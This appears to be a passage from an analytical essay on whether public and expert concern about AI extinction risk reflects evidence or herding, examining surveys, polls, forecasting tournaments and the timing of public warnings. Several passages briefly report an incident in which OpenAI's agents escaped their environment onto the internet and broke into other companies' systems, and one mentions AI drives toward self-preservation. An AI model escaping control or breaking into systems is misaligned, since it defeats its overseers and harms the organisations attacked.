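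A narrow spread of estimates would also mean little if a poll's organisers had chosen people who already agreed. One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained of an echo chamber, saying that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, given them memos by central members of that cluster to read, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. AI Impacts avoided this problem by writing to every author it could reach from its chosen conferences and journal.

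### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

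Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question with five outcomes but not to the general extinction question, which also had a median of 5%. In response to the broader complaint, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, said that at least one survey should measure whether researchers take existential risk seriously. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

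Non-response is a bigger worry. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and about 15% took part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the leading AI ethics conferences.

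AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It also notes that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only 10.3% had a particular interest in the impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers cannot have been a large share of respondents. Some groups responded less often than others, but their opinions differed from other respondents' in different ways. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher risk estimates.

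None of this proves what the 85% who didn't reply believe. If half of the 15% who replied gave an estimate of 5% or more, that is only 7.5% of the researchers contacted, and in principle everyone else could think the risk negligible. But the respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, and their views are probably similar to those of many who ignored the email. The median among all the researchers contacted may be lower, but a median close to zero would be surprising.

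The third objection is that AI Impacts has received funds from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that has also supported campaigns about AI risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies those campaigns, said some researchers are uncomfortable letting the movement set the agenda. Grace answered that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went on payments meant to reduce bias. Grace has also published a detailed case against the view that AI will cause extinction.

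A sponsor or a skewed sample could easily affect the level of the estimates, but would be less likely to hide a large change, because a constant bias cancels out when surveys are compared. The sample did change in 2023, when AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among respondents from the new and old venues. The critics' objections therefore cast more doubt on the size of the estimates than on their stability.

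The two sides have similar doubts about the forecasts. Dietterich doubts that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis, and Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Grace values them mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

### News that should have deflated concern

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Many observers saw this as a defeat for the people most worried about AI risk. In February 2025, governments that had met in Britain in 2023 to discuss AI safety met again in Paris for a summit focused on investment and opportunity.

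The Pew Research Center's repeated poll of Americans spans both events. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned jumped from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was 51% in August 2024, nine months after the crisis at OpenAI, and 50% in June 2025, four months after Paris. Changes of one point are well within sampling error.

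Pew's question is an imperfect measure of AI risk concern, because a person who fears only for their job can truthfully answer "more concerned". Polls a year apart could also miss a dip lasting a few weeks. But neither event caused a lasting reversal in general concern.

The third candidate is more recent. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, the Trump administration rejected calls to slow AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the administration's argument that America cannot pause because China will not. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump himself resisted a slowdown for the same reason. In their October poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

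That poll has no earlier wave for comparison. The nearest thing to a baseline for extinction is an October 2025 YouGov survey, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). It is easier to agree that there is a "moderate risk" of disaster than that disaster is "somewhat likely", so the difference between these figures may not reflect a rise in concern. There is certainly no sign that concern collapsed. But any reassurance from the White House had to compete with alarming news, including an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face.

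None of the three events brought much evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A boardroom struggle shows who controls a company. If China would refuse to pause, that is a reason to keep building whether or not the systems are safe. Even a fragile opinion could therefore have survived all three events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each event had a 20% chance of causing a visible drop in concern if concern were fragile and a 5% chance if it were solid. The absence of a drop would then be 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, times as likely if concern were fragile as if it were solid. If the crisis at OpenAI and the Paris summit count as two independent tests, someone who began at even odds should still think there is about a 41% chance that concern is fragile.

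The Paris summit is a better test of reputational pressure. If members of the public had professed concern because governments approved of it, some might have stopped when governments turned to other topics. There is no sign of this in Pew's figures, though the average American probably wasn't following the summit.

People's views on policy also seem to survive opposing arguments. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found the same majority for binding oversight across its framings and across political parties, and 86% supported a guaranteed off switch. But the institute is an advocacy group that chooses its own framings, and an off switch is easy to support at almost any level of risk.

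### An hour at Harvard

Polls that survey different people each time cannot show who changed their mind. A study of one public event tracked individuals, although the event was likely to raise their concern rather than lower it. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a conversation for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that training on human text makes language models easier to align with human values. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

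*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the audience's answers to the same anonymous questions before and after the event. People chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the width of the ranges exaggerates the change. The average, using the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Of the rest, 29 people chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one. In odds, the average rose from about 1.02:1 to 1.32:1, a factor of 1.3, which is roughly what Carol learned from seeing Bob adopt the operation.

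The people who knew least moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row rests on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence that experts find the case less convincing. The general pattern is clearer. It could have an innocent explanation, since people learn more from an argument they have never heard. It also fits deference to a confident speaker, because newcomers know less and are therefore less able to resist one. The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%.

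Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for only about half of the audience, and some of those people may have felt pressure to agree with what they had just heard. Soares was also the speaker and co-wrote the study. Because the audience chose to attend, the starting figure can't be used to estimate national opinion. This is less of a problem for the comparison between newcomers and people with more experience, since both groups chose to come.

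Before the talk, people's risk estimates had no significant correlation with how familiar they were with the arguments. Newcomers were about as worried as those who knew the arguments well, so detailed knowledge can't have been the main source of their concern.

### Evidence, inertia or naive herding

Opinion may be stable for at least three reasons. People may have plenty of independent evidence, they may repeat the same answer out of habit, or they may have mistaken many people who were only following others for independent sources and become too confident to change their minds.

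Naive herding doesn't fit the AI researchers' estimates well. Hundreds of prominent people signed the extinction statement between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If a researcher who started at 5% had treated just 50 of those signatures as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio of about 117 would have raised their estimate to 86%. The median was 5% in both surveys. Some researchers may have ignored the statement, and others may have changed their estimates without affecting the median, but if most had counted signatures this way, the median would have risen noticeably.

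Separate evidence explains the wide spread of researchers' answers better than it explains their steady median of 5%. If that median summarised what thousands of people had learned, it should have shifted when their timelines shortened by 13 years, and people who had never thought about the question should not have arrived at the same figure. Many researchers, given a strange question and a few seconds to answer, probably choose a small round number out of habit, and a new sample does the same the next year. If so, the median is neither a cascade nor the pooled judgement of 2,778 experts. Outsiders may learn more from the researchers who gave unusual answers for specific reasons, whichever side they are on.

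Public concern followed a different path, rising by 14 points in Pew's poll within a year of ChatGPT's release and then levelling off. The rise fits a common shock at least as well as it fits copying. Most people have little private evidence about extinction, so separate discoveries probably do not explain why concern has stayed steady. Habit or naive herding could explain it, but annual averages cannot distinguish between them. The public also has not yet faced the kind of news that would break a cascade in the 1992 model, such as clear evidence that a feared danger is smaller than experts had thought.

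A better test could reuse the Harvard design, with an equally able sceptic speaking to a similar audience for an hour and the same questions asked before and after. If newcomers' estimates fell by 12 points, as readily as they rose in the original study, their concern would be easy to move in either direction. If their estimates hardly changed, the next step would be to ask what evidence they had in mind.

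## Does concern follow what others say?

The newcomers in the Harvard audience may have raised their estimates because of Nate Soares's arguments, or simply because Soares seemed so sure.

People depend on public signals when they change their view because they learn what others think, without learning anything new about AI itself. This describes someone who decided Soares must have good reasons for his view because he was so well informed, but not someone who accepted his argument about how companies train AI systems. The Harvard surveys can't be used to separate these two cases. Other studies come closer because the researchers controlled what participants learned about one another's opinions.

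### Forecasters who heard the other side

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions about politics and economics. The others were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, superforecasters or specialists. They then joined mixed teams, where the two groups read each other's estimates and argued about them.

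At the end of the tournament, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Kauk describes the gap as roughly an order of magnitude. Citations of the tournament can easily omit this gap. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites it for "roughly a 3% chance", which is the specialists' figure alone.

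If each side had given the other's judgement as much weight as its own, both would have finished near 1.1%, the midpoint on a scale of odds. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same prior odds can't go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. The forecasters kept disagreeing, so they either started from different assumptions or gave their opponents less credit than perfectly rational people would.

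*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports a longer follow-up, in which 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, took part in an eight-week project. At the end, the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other, and in odds the worried group's estimate was still about 200 times the sceptics'.

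This is fairly good evidence that people who have thought hard about AI risk don't adopt an estimate just because a clever person holds it. But most of them probably knew roughly what their opponents believed before they arrived, and hearing a familiar opinion again is no reason to change one's mind. They may also have formed their original views by trusting colleagues, so an AI safety researcher who ignores superforecasters might still have adopted a coworker's estimate of 20%.

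The forecasters' stubbornness may have made them somewhat less accurate, but it helps everybody else. Had they all settled on 1.1%, an onlooker might have mistaken their agreement for strong evidence. In Banerjee's restaurant example, by contrast, diners harm those behind them by following others too readily.

### Three rounds of expert ratings

The Delphi method exposes experts to one another's views less directly. They answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. They cannot defer to a famous name because they do not know who gave which answer, but they can still see what most of the group thinks.

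Saeri and colleagues used this method with 272 AI experts from 37 countries. In September 2025 the experts rated 24 risks from AI, and for most questions each expert rated only the risks they knew well. In October they saw how the whole panel had answered, along with other experts' written reasons, and could revise their ratings. They did this again in November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

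The main results include the final ratings but don't show how far the ratings moved between rounds. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate this. For now, the best evidence of movement is a selection of the experts' comments. One expert raised their rating of AI users' vulnerability to privacy loss to the highest level, explaining that users can't control what happens to the data they type in. Another decided "after further reflection" that regulators were highly responsible for AI systems that work worse for some groups than for others.

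Other experts saw the majority view and rejected it. One complained that colleagues had underestimated how actively users push chatbots into producing toxic content. Another wrote that the consensus on who was responsible for security flaws "doesn't reflect reality". Saeri and colleagues chose the comments partly for clarity and variety, so they aren't a reliable basis for estimating how often experts deferred to the majority. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which probably led to fewer revisions because keeping an old rating took no effort.

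Even an exact measure of how much the experts changed their ratings would be hard to interpret, because they saw each other's reasons as well as ratings. The expert who became more worried about privacy may have learned something new from a colleague's comment, or may have noticed being in a minority and then found a reason to leave it. A future panel could help separate these effects by showing half its members only the ratings and the other half only the reasons.

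The disagreement that remained after three rounds is more informative. The experts typically expected "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply over the chance of a catastrophe, and especially over misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's own. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to pick their top three concerns from the 24 risks, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular option. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. If the experts had been following one another, they would surely have agreed more.

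None of these ratings measures AI risk concern directly. In this study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, far short of extinction. Some panelists had also nominated themselves, and only about 20% of the 826 experts the researchers invited by email or through colleagues took part.

The study also shows how an expert judgement can sound more certain when it is repeated in public. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, states in bold that 18 of the 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes" over five years, and the next sentence attributes this to expert judgement. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues caution that the numbers summarise beliefs rather than tested frequencies, and that slightly different definitions could move some risks across the 10% threshold. Someone who repeats only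 the bold line conveys more certainty than the experts expressed.

### Does knowing the arguments make experts worry?

Experts can also rely on the same public literature. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Only 21% knew it fairly well or better, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

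Experts who knew the concept were slightly less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. They were also less likely to think that people can always turn off badly behaved AI, and this link was somewhat stronger (−0.30, or about 9% of the variation). How well experts knew any of the terms had almost no relationship with whether they agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

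Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with it. But concern could easily come before familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Experts who learn the vocabulary of AI safety also usually meet the people who use it, and could pick up concern from them.

Ten safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a single fellowship programme, may explain much of the relationship. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. If they were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, this difference between groups would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.19,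 even with no effect of familiarity on opinion within each group. The two-point gap and the standard deviation are guesses, but a repeat of the survey should check whether the relationship holds among academics alone.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random: a summary of the risks by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Those who read the warnings became at most slightly more concerned, and the changes were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. Still, the results make it seem unlikely that one good essay persuades most experts.

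Another of Field's results points more toward independent thinking. Just over half of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% had at most heard of the term, at least one respondent in seven must have held this belief while knowing little or nothing about the theory. They may have worked it out for themselves or picked it up from another source, such as a film.

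### Telling the public what experts think

Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues tested whether ordinary people follow experts in a study of COVID-19 vaccination in the Czech Republic, published in *Nature* in 2022. They told a random half of the participants only what doctors thought of the vaccines. About 90% of doctors trusted them, but members of the public commonly guessed that only half did. People who learned the true figure became about four percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, and the difference was still visible nine months later.

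To run the same experiment on AI, researchers would have to choose a figure to tell people, and the choice isn't obvious. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. This might alarm someone who had never thought about the subject and reassure someone who had been expecting disaster. If the public depends heavily on expert opinion, the figure should raise some people's estimates and lower others'. If it raised everyone's, the researchers would have to suspect that people were reacting to the mention of extinction rather than to what experts believe.

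Researchers have tested the effect of a message's topic more often than the effect of who endorses it. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study in which more than 10,000 people saw different stories about AI. Stories of future catastrophe raised concern, but people remained more worried about present problems such as job losses, bias and disinformation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the most effective.

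So people respond to warnings about catastrophe, but they don't simply adopt the priorities of whoever is warning them. Both studies leave open whether a famous scientist's name would have made a difference. The campaign test also measured how well a message might mobilise people, and people can believe in a danger without wanting to campaign about it.

### Liberals, conservatives and the same news

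Between 2023 and 2026, American liberals became more worried that AI would end humanity, while conservatives did not. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the concerned share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

The odds that a liberal was concerned more than doubled, from 0.72 to 1.56, while a conservative's odds barely changed. Both groups lived through the same releases of more capable models. If those releases had been the only influence and everyone had interpreted them the same way, concern should have risen among conservatives too. Something other than the technical news must have affected at least one of the groups.

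The partisan split may have arisen because people follow sources they trust. Few people read technical reports, so most hear about AI from politicians, commentators and friends, who tend to share their politics. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, American students judged a welfare proposal mainly by which party they thought supported it rather than by its contents. If partisans treat AI the same way, liberals may have followed sources who became more alarmed, conservatives may have followed sources who remained calm, or both. We can't tell from the split alone which side was copying, because it would look the same if liberals were responding sensibly to the evidence and conservatives were deferring to President Trump, who dismisses such fears.

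Political circumstances also changed between the two polls. A liberal who trusted the government to control AI in 2023 might reasonably have trusted it less after Trump returned to office in 2025, and a conservative might have trusted it more. The chance that AI ends humanity depends partly on how governments respond to AI, so people could draw different conclusions from the same model release without copying anyone. The makeup of each group may also have changed, as some people stopped calling themselves liberal or conservative.

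Other polls also find a partisan gap, but its size varies. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken on 18–21 September. A Politico poll taken a few days earlier found a much smaller gap on whether AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of this.

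That 60% is hard to reconcile with simple obedience to a party leader, since most Trump voters saw a risk that Trump had dismissed. Either they were listening to somebody else, or they had formed their own opinion. Researchers could test the influence of the source by giving conservatives the same warning about AI, telling some that it came from a well-known conservative and others that it came from a well-known liberal. Any difference in concern between the two groups would be due to the source.

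### Four polls in four weeks

Pollsters questioned Americans about AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, soon after prominent industry figures had issued new warnings. The poll most directly about human extinction was Politico's, which the London firm Public First conducted online among 2,064 adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. In it, 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate, for a total of 63%.

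CBS News asked about harm to people, not extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a national poll that asked about survival. The fourth poll, which Ortutay and Sanders reported in October, was by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Their article, which Fortune also published as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), contains no figure for extinction.

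| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Taken 13–15 September | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| CBS | Published 18 September | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | A majority worried |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% said very or somewhat concerned |
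| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% said too fast |

These figures may not be comparable with the 53% who told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. If they were, the share would have risen to 63% in eleven months and to 73% two weeks later, as one would expect if famous people's warnings had frightened the public.

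Differences in the polls' wording could account for this entire rise. Suppose nobody's opinion changed, and 73% of Americans put the chance of extinction at 2% or more, 63% at 5% or more and 53% at 10% or more. If people say they are "concerned" from 2% upwards, call the risk "moderate" from 5%, and call disaster "somewhat likely" from 10%, the three polls would get exactly the results they did. These thresholds are invented, but people must have real ones, and nobody knows what they are.

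Experts' answers also vary with definitions. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave most of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments used stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths rather than one million, so the gap doesn't show that experts had become many times more worried.

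Measuring a jump in concern requires the same pollster to ask a similar sample the same question before and after the warnings. Quinnipiac University has done this for one question, and found that 53% of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. YouGov, however, described concern as rising quickly in the title of its September article. The results don't necessarily conflict, because people could easily become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their own lives worse.

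Even a clear jump in concern in September would not have shown that people were following others' opinions, because the warnings coincided with news that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. That news was information about AI itself. To separate the two influences, a pollster would need to find people who had heard about one but not the other.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and only 26% saw the warnings as marketing. Many people evidently distrust these leaders in general but find them more believable when they criticise their own products, which is sensible because the leaders could lose from such criticism.

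Some of the public's sources are much older than the warnings. Ron Theusch, the truck driver worried about his job, brought up the 1984 film *The Terminator* when talking about AI, and said that people relate to it. A person whose fear of AI began with a film depends on a public signal, but not on anything a laboratory employee said in 2026.

### Two hundred models and a handful of sources

People who have never discussed AI with one another may still share most of their sources. The language models in Kauk's experiment are an extreme example. Each one answered without access to the web or the other models' answers, yet their estimates clustered around 10%.

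Newer models also agree more closely. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. The estimates did not rise with release date. Newer models may agree more because they analyze the subject better, or because developers trained them on more of the same text, including published estimates of the risk. Kauk suggests testing this by training models without those published estimates and checking whether they still produce an estimate of 10%.

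More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. This pattern doesn't look like plain repetition. If capable models assess the evidence better, it might contain some information about the risk, but it might equally reflect differences in how companies train their expensive models.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much shared sources reduce the value of a large group. Suppose that n respondents are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they make separate mistakes and 1 if they all make the same one. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent respondents:

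effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 241 models with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent models is about 2. With a correlation of 0.1, it is less than 10. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 when the correlation is 0.1.

Nobody knows ρ for the models or for any human group. It can't be inferred from close agreement, because accurate and independent respondents would also agree closely. But the formula explains why a poll of 2,064 people can give an excellent estimate of what Americans think about extinction and hardly any evidence about extinction itself. Random sampling makes errors about public opinion largely independent, but it doesn't remove the errors that Americans share because they watch the same news and, increasingly, ask the same chatbots, as in Wang's model of analysts who consult one AI.

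### When it makes sense to defer

Following informed people is often the right thing to do. A patient who takes a medicine because doctors trust it is behaving reasonably, and would probably do worse by reading a few papers and deciding alone. The same is true of someone who worries about AI because leading AI scientists do. But if people would have believed a trusted scientist whatever the scientist said, their agreement gives an onlooker no further evidence about the risk, even if they had good reasons for their trust.

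People who are choosy about whom they trust can add evidence, as the diners who glanced through the window did. Suppose a member of the public accepts 80% of well-founded warnings but only 60% of unfounded ones, which sometimes sound evasive. Each acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. If 20 such people judged a warning separately and all accepted it, the combined ratio would be over 300.

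But they would probably rely on the same clues, such as a Nobel Prize or a calm manner on television, and so make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 20 people would provide about as much evidence as two independent people, for a combined ratio of about 1.8. An onlooker could learn more from one audience member who had noticed something different, like the patient in a kidney queue who knows why the others refused the kidney.

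## The order and timing of public warnings

The kidney queue was useful because everybody knew the order in which people had decided. Public warnings about AI have dates too, and these often show whether one speaker could have been following another.

An information cascade should produce a chain of warnings, each from someone who had seen the one before. A common shock should produce a cluster of warnings soon after a technical event, while separate evidence should produce warnings scattered over months or years. If people were already worried and could choose when to speak, there should be a long silence and then a rush of warnings.

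The date of a warning shows when someone spoke, but the first three predictions are mainly about when people changed their minds. A scientist who became worried in 2019 and first said so in September 2026 would look the same in a list of announcements as one who became worried that month.

### Warnings and technical events since 2022

Most of the 2026 technical events below come from a list by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) of the events that alarmed them most between 2025 and August 2026. The list appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an article for the first anniversary of the book of the same name. All three campaign against building superintelligence, so their list leaves out reassuring news.

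| Date | Technical event | Public warning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |
| 22 March 2023 | | An open letter calls for a six-month pause |
| 1 May 2023 | | Hinton explains why he left Google |
| 30 May 2023 | | Statement on extinction risk |
| May 2024 | | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI |
| July–August 2025 | AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad; OpenAI releases GPT-5 | |
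| 22 October 2025 | | Statement on superintelligence |
| 26 January 2026 | | Amodei publishes a long essay on AI's dangers |
| February 2026 | | Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic |
| March–April 2026 | Anthropic finds exceptional hacking ability in its Mythos model and announces a programme to limit the damage | |
| May–July 2026 | OpenAI's agents escape onto the internet and later break into other companies' systems | |
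| July 2026 | | 1,171 laboratory employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Late July 2026 | OpenAI makes the incident public | |
| 26 August 2026 | The evaluator METR publishes its investigation of the incident | |
| 8–13 September 2026 | | Coxon's resignation, the replies to it and Amodei's call to slow down |

The letter of March 2023 looks most like a response to a technical event. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, dated it eight days after GPT-4's release. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hinton's announcement came 48 days after the release and the extinction statement 77 days after it, so by then anyone reacting to GPT-4 had also had time to read other people's reactions.

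The same institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement came 11 weeks after the release of GPT-5, which had disappointed many users, so a common shock does not obviously explain its timing. The organisers may simply have been ready to publish in October.

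Amodei's January essay fits even less well. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the 38-page essay warned that superhuman AI could soon do civilisation-level damage. Anthropic found Mythos's hacking ability only afterwards, though Amodei, its chief executive, may well have had other private information by January.

Technical events have also become so frequent that a warning could easily follow one closely by chance. If notable events happen at random about once a month, there is a 37% chance that at least one occurred in the two weeks before any given date. If they happen twice a month, the chance is 61%. Even if every warning caused by a technical event appeared within two weeks, a gap that short would be only 2.7 times as likely for a caused warning as for a coincidental one in the first case, and 1.6 times as likely in the second.

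### Two changes of mind in 2023

Hinton and Bengio both explained why they had changed their minds, and their explanations are more informative than the dates alone. When Hinton left Google, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer thought so. His main reason was the comparison between brains and digital models. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, notes that Hinton resigned partly to speak more freely about the dangers. The announcement on 1 May is therefore better evidence of when he became free to speak than of when he changed his mind.

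Bengio wrote in 2023 that he had known the arguments about AI risk for years without taking them to heart. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but in the months after ChatGPT's release he came to think it might be a few years or a couple of decades away. He signed the March letter. Hinton did not sign it, but he could easily have seen Bengio's name on it five weeks before his own announcement.

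Hinton and Bengio are old friends who shared the 2018 Turing Award, so at least one probably influenced the other. But they gave different reasons. Hinton's was about how digital minds learn, while Bengio's was about how soon machines would match people. If one had simply followed the other's signature, he would probably not have come up with a separate argument. Both were also responding to the same new generation of language models, so their conclusions were not fully independent.

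The third winner of that year's award, Yann LeCun, saw the same models and remained unconvinced that they were a step towards catastrophe. An onlooker should count his judgement too, but news reports about converts leave out people who looked at the same evidence and did not convert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful expert would become alarmed by these models with probability 60% if AI were dangerous and 30% if it were not. Each alarmed expert then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each unalarmed one has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. Two alarmed experts would multiply the odds of danger by 4, but including the unalarmed one reduces that to about 2.3.

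### What a list of signatures conceals

The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem* that its signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The first names all appeared on the same day, but the signatories may have made up their minds at different times.

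Organisers usually collect signatures privately for weeks before publishing them. They may send everybody the same text without any names, in which case people decide separately. Or they may approach the most famous scientists first and show their names to everyone else, which can influence later signatories. The published list looks the same either way. Organisers also tend to arrange names by prominence. *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, puts chief scientists and other senior figures at the top, so a reader can't tell whether they signed first or last.

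A list also leaves out the people who declined to sign. A total of 1,171 signatures would be much more impressive if 1,200 people had been invited than if 20,000 had. Adding up names across several statements also counts many people more than once. Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement, but he is one person with one set of evidence. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon also signed the superintelligence statement. Their signatures show how widely the concern had spread, but neither man is likely to have had private evidence about the technology.

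A joint statement can also remove the need for anyone to speak first. In the earlier example of ten researchers who were all afraid to speak, one slightly more timid colleague was enough to keep nine silent. With a joint statement, each could sign on condition that the others did. The list of signatures may reveal many separate judgements that would never have appeared one at a time, although their shared date makes them look just like coordinated copying.

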